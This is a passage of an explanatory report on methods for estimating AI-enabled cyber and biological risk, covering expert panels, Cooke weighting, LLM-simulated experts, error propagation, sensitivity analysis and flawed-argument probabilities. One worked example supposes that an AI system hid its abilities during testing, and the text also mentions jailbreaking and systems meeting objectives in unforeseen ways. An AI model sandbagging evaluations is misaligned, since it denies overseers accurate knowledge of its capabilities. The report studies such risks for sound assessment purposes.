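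SaferAI ran a variant of this for one of its nine cyber scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. They made their first estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and then estimated again alone. Ten parameters for each of five tasks make 50 estimates a round, each with a range and a degree of confidence, although SaferAI shortened the list by skipping steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. That is very little compared with the losses in question, so the experts' time is probably the main obstacle to running more panels.

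Some of the experts' answers were odd. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower than it, although the AI system was supposed to be helping the attacker. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however hard. The nine experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may just be because a probability can't exceed 1.

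They also checked whether the experts knew the limits of their own knowledge. The true values are unknown, so the test was whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts allowed for being in a minority and others hardly did. This test compares the experts only with each other, so it would not reveal whether all nine were wrong in the same direction.

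### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which compares experts' estimates with the truth. Alongside the real questions, the analyst asks "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. One might be how many ransomware attacks a country's police recorded last year. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time, and below the high value 95% of the time.

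The analyst then counts where the true answers fell and calculates

2N × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in an interval and p is the share that should have. The result is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. A standard statistical table (chi-square, three degrees of freedom) converts it into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Anyone can be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor.

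Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate the third step of the invented case, the probability that an intruder copies and locks the data in time:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate for third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 77% | 0.03 |
| Professor | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 23% | 0.05 |
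| Consultant | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0% | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the average is 0.06, which gives an expected harm of $12 million a year. With Cooke's weights, the average is about 0.035 and the expected harm is about $7 million. Using the median, 0.05, gives $10 million. The consultant sounded the most certain because he gave the narrowest ranges, but seven of the ten true answers fell outside them.

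The weighting is harder to justify for the professor. Her calibration score of 0.10 means that about one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would score at least as badly on ten questions, yet she gets less than a third of the investigator's weight. More seed questions would help only if skill at answering them carries over to the real question. An expert who knows last year's ransomware figures may be little better at judging how much an AI system that doesn't exist yet will help an attacker. SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight. This avoids rewarding irrelevant skill, but it gives a consultant like this one a third of the weight on a panel of three.

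### GovAI's survey on computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applied expert judgement to a narrower danger. A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Two worms that encrypted data, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017, soon after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools developed by the American National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. They call tools like the leaked ones "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no click from the victim and give the attacker extensive control. They argue that the difficulty of writing these exploits is the main thing that keeps less skilled hackers from releasing similar worms.

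Respondents compared two situations. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, anyone can download an AI system without safeguards, and a study at the end of 2025 finds that the system enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work.

Halstead and Righetti's risk model has five classes of attacker. For each class, it multiplies the probability that its members could launch a worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing. It combines the five results with an OR gate to get the probability of at least one attack, then multiplies that by the damage. Respondents supplied the probabilities, and Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figure, between $1 billion and $150 billion. They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, in case the model had the wrong structure.

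They ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Of the 33 people they invited, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in the summer of 2025. A second wave that winter, which asked only for the model's probabilities, again drew 13 superforecasters but only four experts. The direct estimates for 2026, all from the first wave, were:

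| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with the AI capability | 41% (3.5 times the baseline) | 15% (3 times the baseline) |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti summarise the change in expected damage as a two- to fivefold increase. Their risk model, which covers only the first major worm, gave a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

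They think the baseline figures in the table are too high. Worms of this kind have caused about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009, a tenth or less of what the respondents expected if AI made no further progress. Very small probabilities may explain much of the gap. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at about 0.1%. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected damage, and few people can tell whether they mean 0.1% or 0.01%.

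The ratios may be useful even if the dollar figures are wrong. Applying the experts' 4.5-fold increase to the historical $1 billion gives an extra $3.5 billion a year, which is within the risk model's range. This works only if the respondents exaggerated by the same factor in both situations, and there is no way to check that they did.

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge the other weaknesses. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts, and the group was so small that one person could shift the median. Respondents couldn't discuss and revise their answers, so this was not a Delphi panel. Most of the questions were about a hypothetical situation, so nobody will ever be able to score the answers. They want readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides. They also report that their own estimates of the size of the risk broadly agreed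 with those of the experts and superforecasters, but all three sets of risk-model results use the same damage range, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Halstead and Righetti also asked when AI would reach the capability in their scenario, a forecast that can eventually be checked against events. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, according to the report's summary, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Anthropic's Mythos model, which came after these forecasts, wrote 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. The company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti did not think their threshold had been reached when they wrote, partly because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. But they could not rule out that such a version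 would reach it, and they now consider the forecasts conservative.

Experts and forecasters were more clearly wrong about AI progress in a study of epidemic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a large language model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected no model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

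Halstead and Righetti justify surveys by citing the well-documented accuracy of group medians, arguing that random and systematic errors both tend to cancel out. But systematic errors cancel out only if they differ from person to person. Here most of the group was wrong in the same direction, so surveying more people like them would not have changed the median much.

Expert forecasts have also been too high. In a randomised trial, people attempted three core laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the help of language models from mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with forecasts. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group to succeed, and 7% did. For the group with language models, the median forecast was 27% and the result was 5%. Superforecasters came closer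 than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

The people in these studies underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help someone doing laboratory work. An analyst who knew only about the first mistake might raise every expert estimate of AI risk, including those that were already too high. Many forecasts also can't be checked for a long time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 above 50%, and it could take until 2050 to find out whether they were too pessimistic.

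### What a wrong date does to a conditional estimate

The 1.5% is a conditional estimate. It gives the risk if AI has a certain capability, so a mistake about when the capability arrives doesn't make it wrong. The mistake matters once an analyst uses it to calculate the overall risk. Suppose the analyst believes there is a 10% chance that AI will have the capability in time, and for simplicity treats 0.3% as the risk without it:

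0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%

If AI turns out to have the capability already, the result more than triples to 1.5%, although no expert has changed their mind about how dangerous the capability is.

But switching to 1.5% could also be a mistake. Experts who expected a model to pass the virology test in the 2030s may have imagined one with many other abilities, such as coaching a beginner through the practical work. A model that passed in 2025 may lack them. If the 1.5% holds only for a model that can coach beginners, the 0.3% holds otherwise, and there is a 25% chance that o3 can coach them, the estimate is 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.75 × 0.3% = 0.6%. The laboratory trial makes this reading more plausible, and most of the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of an outbreak in 2028 after seeing its results.

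Basing estimates on conditions closer to the harm would avoid some of this. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and if a study of a whole attack also produced significant results. A written test can't show whether that condition holds, but a laboratory trial can come close. In the trial above, the group with language models did no better than the group without them.

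Expert estimates can also depend on safeguards. The experts in the epidemic study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% assuming that AI companies had measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies only if both safeguards exist.

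### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine scenarios, each of which has several parameters estimated at several levels of difficulty. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had the model reason through each question as each expert. A second round barely changed the quality of the answers, so SaferAI used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

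SaferAI compared estimates from human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where it had both. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Such differences compound when the quantities are multiplied together. For example, halving the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per success would reduce estimated damage from $10 million a year to $1.25 million. In SaferAI's model, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

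Simulating experts with a language model is cheap, but the simulated experts' answers were less consistent than the human ones. The prompts specified that an AI system able to solve a given task could also solve all the easier ones, so the estimated help to an attacker should never fall as the tasks get harder. For some parameters, the estimates fell anyway. Murray and colleagues suggest that these estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or even a more accurate ranking of difficulty than their own. The simulated experts were also less consistent than the humans in how they expressed uncertainty.

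The five characters played by one language model agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because they share the model's training data and any bias in it. If published writing on cybercrime contains little about how many attackers there are, all five will be guessing from the same limited information. Averaging their answers reduces random variation but doesn't correct the error they share.

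Language models helped rank the tasks in one of SaferAI's two benchmarks by difficulty, with a human expert checking a sample. A language model then estimated how dangerous an AI system would be if it could solve those tasks. If language models tend to misjudge what makes hacking hard, the same misjudgement could affect both the ranking and the estimate, and the results would still look consistent.

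The most serious objection is probably that nobody has calibrated the simulated experts. Their agreement with nine human experts doesn't show that their estimates are accurate, and where the two groups disagreed, nobody knows which was closer to the truth. Cooke's method could help in principle, since a language model can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon. But the model may have memorised the answers from its training data, just as models memorised the solutions to coding problems, so the questions would have to be about things that became known only after its training ended. Until someone runs such a test, simulated experts are more useful for identifying which parameters need a human panel than for replacing one.

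### What a structured estimate exposes

An analyst could instead describe an AI system to the experts and ask them for the total risk, which may seem simpler given how uncertain each answer is. The experts could then allow for things that risk models often leave out, such as many more criminals adopting an attack that pays well or companies improving their defences after the first losses. An analyst who asks only narrow questions may get agreement on each of them and then combine the answers in a way that most of the experts would reject.

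Defenders of structured estimates reply that a total hides disagreements about its inputs. In the invented case, one expert might estimate 2,000 attempts a year and a 2.5% success rate at the third step, while another estimates 500 attempts and 10%. With the first two steps as before, both expect one success and $10 million of harm, so someone who asked only for the total would think they agreed. If police records then showed 2,000 attempts, the first expert would have no reason to change his estimate, but the second would have to raise his to $40 million or explain why the third step is harder than he thought.

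In the worm survey, the groups' totals were also mostly within a factor of ten of each other, but respondents disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. The totals alone would not have revealed these disagreements, which further research could address.

Asking experts to estimate the total directly as well takes only a few more questions, and Halstead and Righetti's survey shows why this is useful. They gave the direct estimates less weight because those estimates differed from the historical record. In another survey, a gap between the direct estimates and the risk model might instead reveal a cause of harm that the experts considered but the model left out.

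## How far does a wrong input move the estimate?

The effect of a wrong input depends on how the risk model uses it. In the invented case of the 1,000 attacks, expected harm is the product of five inputs: the number of attempts, three probabilities and the damage per success. Tripling any one of them therefore triples the result. If the third step succeeds 15% of the time instead of 5%, expected harm is $30 million a year instead of $10 million. Raising the number of attempts to 3,000 would have the same effect.

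When an estimate is the product of its inputs, an error in one input multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the wrong value to the right one. An error of five percentage points raises the estimate by a quarter at the first step, where 0.2 becomes 0.25, but doubles it at the third, where 0.05 becomes 0.10. Small probabilities therefore need the most careful checking, and they often have the least evidence.

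### Sums and differences

A risk model that covers several scenarios adds up their results. Suppose the total is $200 million a year, and attacks on small companies account for $10 million of it. Tripling that $10 million raises the total by only 10%, and it would have to be 21 times as large to double the total. An analyst could reasonably leave such an error for later, unless the same input appears in the other scenarios too. If every scenario takes its number of criminals from one police survey, and the survey missed two-thirds of them, correcting the number triples the total.

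Uplift is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, so an error in one of those figures can cause a larger percentage error in the uplift. In the invented case, the third step succeeds with probability 0.05 with AI and 0.025 without it, so the uplift is $5 million. If the correct figure with AI is 0.03, total harm falls by 40%, to $6 million, but the uplift falls by 80%, to $1 million. If it is 0.02, AI appears to make the attackers less likely to succeed. Errors in inputs shared by both figures matter less. If the correct number of attempts is twice the estimate, the baseline and the uplift both double, so AI still doubles the harm even though both dollar figures were wrong.

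### How errors combine

Usually all five inputs are uncertain at once. Suppose each is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning the analyst is 95% sure that the true value lies between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess. If all five were too low by the full factor, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, an error this large is extremely unlikely, because some inputs will probably be too high while others are too low.

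Analysts often describe such errors with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When independent errors add up, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up too. Five equal errors therefore have five times the variance of one, and a typical size √5, or about 2.24, times as large. Converting back from logarithms gives:

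Independent errors: 3^√5 ≈ 12

Errors that move together: 3^5 = 243

Most real cases lie somewhere between. If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the exponent is √(5 × (1 + 4r)), with these results for the $10 million estimate:

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty factor | Range of expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $0.9 million to $117 million |
| 0.2 | 27 | $0.4 million to $270 million |
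| 0.5 | 70 | $0.1 million to $700 million |
| 1 | 243 | $0.04 million to $2.4 billion |

A correlation of 0.2 between the inputs is too weak for most people to notice on a graph, but it more than doubles the factor because five inputs form ten pairs and every pair contributes.

Correlation between the errors also raises the mean harm. If each best guess is a median, so that the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower, the mean harm is about $22 million with independent errors and $41 million with a correlation of 0.2. The product of the five medians is $10 million in both cases, so an analyst who reports it as "expected harm" will understate the expected harm. The mean is higher than the product because harm is extremely large in the few cases where every input is worse than expected, while harm in the mild cases can't fall below zero.

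Errors can also offset each other. The two experts who disagreed about the number of attempts and the third step both expected one success a year. A simulation that combined one expert's attempts with the other's success rate would produce either 4 successes a year or 0.25, and neither expert believes either figure. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time, as Murray and colleagues do, avoids this problem but can't correct an error that all the experts share.

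### Why AI capabilities move together

The same AI system may help an attacker at every step, and training that makes it a better programmer is likely to make it better at several of those steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system that is useful for writing malware is also likely to be useful for evading detection. They say that most current risk models still assume independent inputs, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Safeguards can also link the steps, because a trick that gets past a system's restrictions at the first step may work at later ones.

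Measurement errors are linked for a similar reason. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios rely on only two benchmarks. If broken tasks make one of them understate what AI can do, every input tied to that benchmark may be too low. Adding up the scenarios then does little to cancel the errors. Suppose nine scenarios of equal size each have a typical error of 60%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total has a typical error of 20%, but if one faulty benchmark caused all nine, the total's typical error is still 60%.

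A Monte Carlo simulation that draws the five inputs independently will put all of them in the top quarter of their ranges about once in 1,000 draws. If the inputs really move together, this should happen in one draw out of four. The simulation almost never produces the worst combinations, so its range is too narrow, and running more draws won't correct that.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public work on AI risk quantification tends to overlook such dependencies. They also describe how attempts can depend on earlier ones. Someone who sends 100 phishing messages without success will learn from the failures and write a different 101st. A risk model that treats every message as a fresh try with the same odds will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

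An analyst can put a common cause into a Bayesian network, as with the attacker's skill in the invented case. If the cause is unclear, the analyst can instead use a copula, a function that joins the inputs' separate ranges into a joint distribution. The analyst keeps each input's range and adds only how strongly high values tend to occur together. SaferAI left copulas out of its cyber models for simplicity.

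Someone has to estimate the correlations between inputs, and ten inputs have 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that these added numbers may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them. An easier check is to run the model once with independent inputs and once with inputs that move together, and to publish both ranges. If both ranges lead to the same decision, nobody needs to estimate the correlations.

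### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a result changes when its inputs change. Murray and colleagues recommend using it to find the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimated range, because better evidence on that input is the most useful. Different methods of sensitivity analysis can rank the same inputs differently.

The simplest method is one-at-a-time analysis, which moves each input from its low value to its high value while the others stay at their best guesses. Suppose the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, the third step and the damage by a factor of 3, and the first two steps by a factor of 1.5. Changing the attempts moves the estimate between $1 million and $100 million. Changing either the third step or the damage moves it between $3.3 million and $30 million, and changing either of the first two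 steps moves it only between $6.7 million and $15 million. The method is quick and easy to follow.

Changing one input at a time misses the effect of combinations. If a filter and a monitoring team both guard an AI system, and the analyst assumes that each stops every attack, switching off either one changes nothing because the other still stops everything. Both assumptions therefore appear irrelevant, although all the harm would come from both being wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that an input's inaccuracy may matter less if large changes to it barely affect the result. That conclusion is safe only if the analyst has also changed the inputs in combination.

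Variance-based analysis lets all the inputs vary at once and divides the variance of the result among them. The basic measure, called a first-order Sobol' index after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is:

variance of (average result for each value of the input) ÷ total variance of the result

This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value. With the ranges above, and using logarithms again, the number of attempts accounts for 66%, the third step and the damage for 15% each, and the first two steps for 2% each. The whole estimate is uncertain by a factor of 17. Learning the number of attempts would cut that to 5, while learning the probabilities of the first two steps would cut it only to 16. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore count attempts before building another break-in test.

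Suppose the filter and the monitoring team each have an independent 10% chance of being useless, and otherwise work perfectly. The first-order index is only 9% for each, and the other 82% of the variance comes from their interaction. The total-order index, which also includes every interaction an input takes part in, is 91% for each. An analyst who calculated only the first-order index would again miss how much the safeguards matter. Both indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, as AI capabilities usually are, because learning one input then reveals something about the others and the shares overlap.

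Shapley analysis accounts for the overlap between inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings among its members, and here it divides the variance among the inputs. The analyst adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages how much more of the variance each explains when it is added. In the safeguards example, the filter explains 9% if it comes first and 91% if it comes second, so its share is 50%, and so is the team's. The shares always add up to 100%, even with correlated inputs. But ten inputs have about 3.6 million orders, so analysts usually have to work from a sample of them.

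Dividing everything among the inputs loses information, because a share of 50% doesn't show whether the filter matters by itself or only in combination. An input can even get a share without affecting harm. If an AI system's general exam score rises and falls with its hacking ability, the score will get a share even though attackers never use the score. Jackson and colleagues also propose checking whether the Shapley ranking stays the same when the expert estimates change. They accept that a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that the model represents real-world risk accurately.

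All of these methods depend on the ranges the analyst enters, and none can test a scenario the model omits. An input entered as a fixed fact gets a share of zero, so an analyst who had entered the late forecasts for the virology test as a fact would have found that the date didn't matter. Ranges from simulated experts could cause a similar problem. Murray and colleagues found that human experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, while the language models expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about more capable AI. A sensitivity analysis based on the simulated answers could therefore give too little weight to the inputs that are hardest to know.

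### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even honest ranges for every input don't allow for a mistake in the reasoning that connects them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, dealt with this problem for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle colliders. They argued that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If r is the calculated risk, f is the chance that the argument is flawed, and q is the risk if it is flawed, then:

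overall risk = (1 − f) × r + f × q

Take a calculated risk of one in a billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand risk if there is a flaw:

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise original calculation would hardly change it.

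Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory did not include radioactive heating, which was then unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

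To estimate how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical retractions. It found that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety study for an American collider put the risk of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a paper identifying a flaw in the study. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around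 to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was lower, below one in a trillion, so correcting a flawed argument doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

The smaller the calculated risk, the more the formula matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 when discussing collider safety. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. By contrast, the 63% chance of a successful attack in the invented case would hardly change if the argument behind it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed.

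But flaws in AI risk models are probably much more common than that, and some affect many inputs at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI system hid its abilities during testing, and that if it did, each of the three steps is twice as likely to succeed as estimated. Expected harm would then be $80 million instead of $10 million, and the overall estimate would be 0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $80 million = $24 million. Two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the tests were wrong.

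### Are the extra numbers only guesses?

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the chance of a flaw or the risk if there is one. The one-in-a-million result is the product of two guesses, and the only number anyone calculated has almost no effect on it. If the risk given a flaw is one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the result becomes one in 10,000. If that risk is one in a million, the result is about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are highly unlikely to be available, but maintain that even crude ones are enough to change how people should view some calculations.

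They are right that leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that it is zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities for AI on similar grounds. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed numbers taken from experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't wait for better ones when doing nothing is one of the options. This justifies using a guess but doesn't make it more reliable.

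A more convincing reply is to calculate what the unknown numbers would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. An accident that destroyed the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the risk of disaster if it was, had to be below 0.00000015. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

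The same method works for an AI developer who claims that the yearly risk of some disaster is below one in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, the claim holds only if the yearly risk given a flaw is below one in 5,000. A regulator can ask the developer to defend that number without proposing its own.

Ord and colleagues also consider that their own reasoning may be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and that people should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the 10% chance that it is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

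The risk given a flaw should be whatever a sensible person would believe without the argument. This keeps the formula from making every activity look dangerous. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but the risk is practically nothing, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. An AI system that can already break into computers poses a more than negligible risk. The formula is much better at showing that a tiny estimate isn't credible than at producing a replacement.

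A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the first example falls back to about two in a billion. CERN's case on black holes had this form. Physicists argued that any black holes would decay, that stable ones couldn't shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the dangerous kind would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. Two AI risk models based on the same benchmark don't give this protection, because one bad benchmark would undermine both.

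### Repairing an estimate after an error

Replacing a wrong input with a better number and rerunning the model often leaves part of the error in place. Suppose the 0.05 for the third step of the invented case came from a benchmark, and auditors discover that the benchmark's automatic checks marked some successful attacks as failures.

The analyst should first trace everything that depends on the 0.05. This is much easier with the kind of register Jackson and colleagues recommend, which lists the assumptions behind each input, the evidence for them and how confident the analysts are. The analyst can then find every number based on the benchmark by searching for its name. The analyst should also check verbal ratings and any safeguards that the developer chose because of the estimate.

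Some connections between inputs don't appear in the model's diagram. SaferAI gives its experts historical rates and incident reports to read before they estimate the effect of AI. If one of those rates is wrong, rerunning the simulation with the correct rate won't help, because the experts had the wrong one in mind when they answered. SaferAI also skipped some steps because it judged that attackers nearly always complete them. If attackers actually complete such a step only 50% of the time, someone has to ask the experts how much AI would help there.

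The next step is to replace the wrong value with a range, giving a reason for each end. The auditors know that the benchmark score was too low, but not by how much. If the checks rejected at most half of the successful attacks, the range is 0.05 to 0.10. Readers would assume that a single new figure had been measured. It is best to settle the range before recomputing the estimate, because people tend to stop correcting once the answer looks right. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias and note that it has affected many great scientists.

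The recomputed expected harm is $10 million to $20 million a year. The baseline stays at $5 million because it comes from historical records, so the uplift is now between $5 million and $15 million. The uplift may therefore have tripled, even though the total has at most doubled.

Finally, the analyst should look for other inputs with the same cause of error. Suppose the 0.1 for the second step came from the same benchmark and could be as high as 0.2. Since one fault affected both numbers, the analyst should vary them together. Expected harm is then between $10 million and $40 million, and the uplift between $5 million and $35 million. Correcting only the input that the auditors reported would miss two-thirds of the possible increase.

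After finding its curve-fitting mistake, METR searched for other questionable choices, which is a good model for this last step. OpenAI's experience with SWE-Bench Pro shows that a replacement needs checking too.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates to risk models, and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation and the failure of a core assumption. A fault in a shared benchmark should count as a trigger for every risk model that uses it, even if the model's own analysts have found nothing wrong.

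## What changes when a failure mode is new or rarely observed?

An analyst can correct a faulty benchmark score because the risk model already contains the number that depends on it. A failure mode, a distinct way a system can go wrong, cannot be included in the model until someone imagines or observes it. If people have imagined it but rarely observed it, the model can include it, but there is little evidence for estimating its risk.

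### Why a sum over known scenarios tends to be too low

The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to a study of the Fukushima nuclear accident, defines risk as the nuclear industry often does, by combining the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be.

R = {(S, L, X)}c

Each scenario S has a likelihood L and a consequence X. The small c stands for "complete", meaning the set includes every scenario, or at least every important one. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether it does.

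Harm can't be negative, so a missing scenario can only add to the total. If an analyst's nine scenarios add up to $200 million a year, and the analyst missed three others worth $30 million each, the true figure is $290 million. The analyst's sum is a reliable lower bound only if it doesn't exaggerate the known scenarios or count overlapping ones twice. Including a missing scenario could raise or lower an estimate of uplift, because AI may help the defenders in that scenario.

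Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify failure modes clearly and limit their number, but a general-purpose AI system can do too many things in too many settings for that. Nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks, and loss of control has no historical cases to start from.

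A lower bound can show that a risk is too high. If a regulator's limit is $100 million and the known scenarios add up to $200 million, missing scenarios can't bring the total back under the limit. But a sum of $60 million doesn't show that the system is within the limit, because missing scenarios could push the total over it.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the usual engineering approach is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by listing its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may meet its objective in a way its designers never considered. To a traditional risk assessor, they write, such a system is like a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

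Wisakanto and colleagues propose searching for hazards systematically instead of starting from the dangers people already discuss. Assessors work through a catalogue of the system's capabilities and knowledge, what its tools and access allow, and which parts of society it could affect. This should find more scenarios, but it can't show that none are left, so they also recommend an ample buffer for unforeseeable ones.

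### What a clean record proves

When testers look for a failure and never see it, the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with their record. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the results are consistent with a rate as high as 1,000 failures per million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that. It would take 3 million clean runs to support a claim of less than one failure per million.

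A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound only to about 0.16%, but it would still matter because it would prove that the failure mode exists.

In 1993, two papers on safety-critical software showed how quickly such testing becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered failure rates as low as those required in aviation. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years on 1,000 computers running continuously. Butler and Finelli argued that having several teams write the program separately and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because different versions may fail on the same inputs, and proving they don't would be just as impractical.

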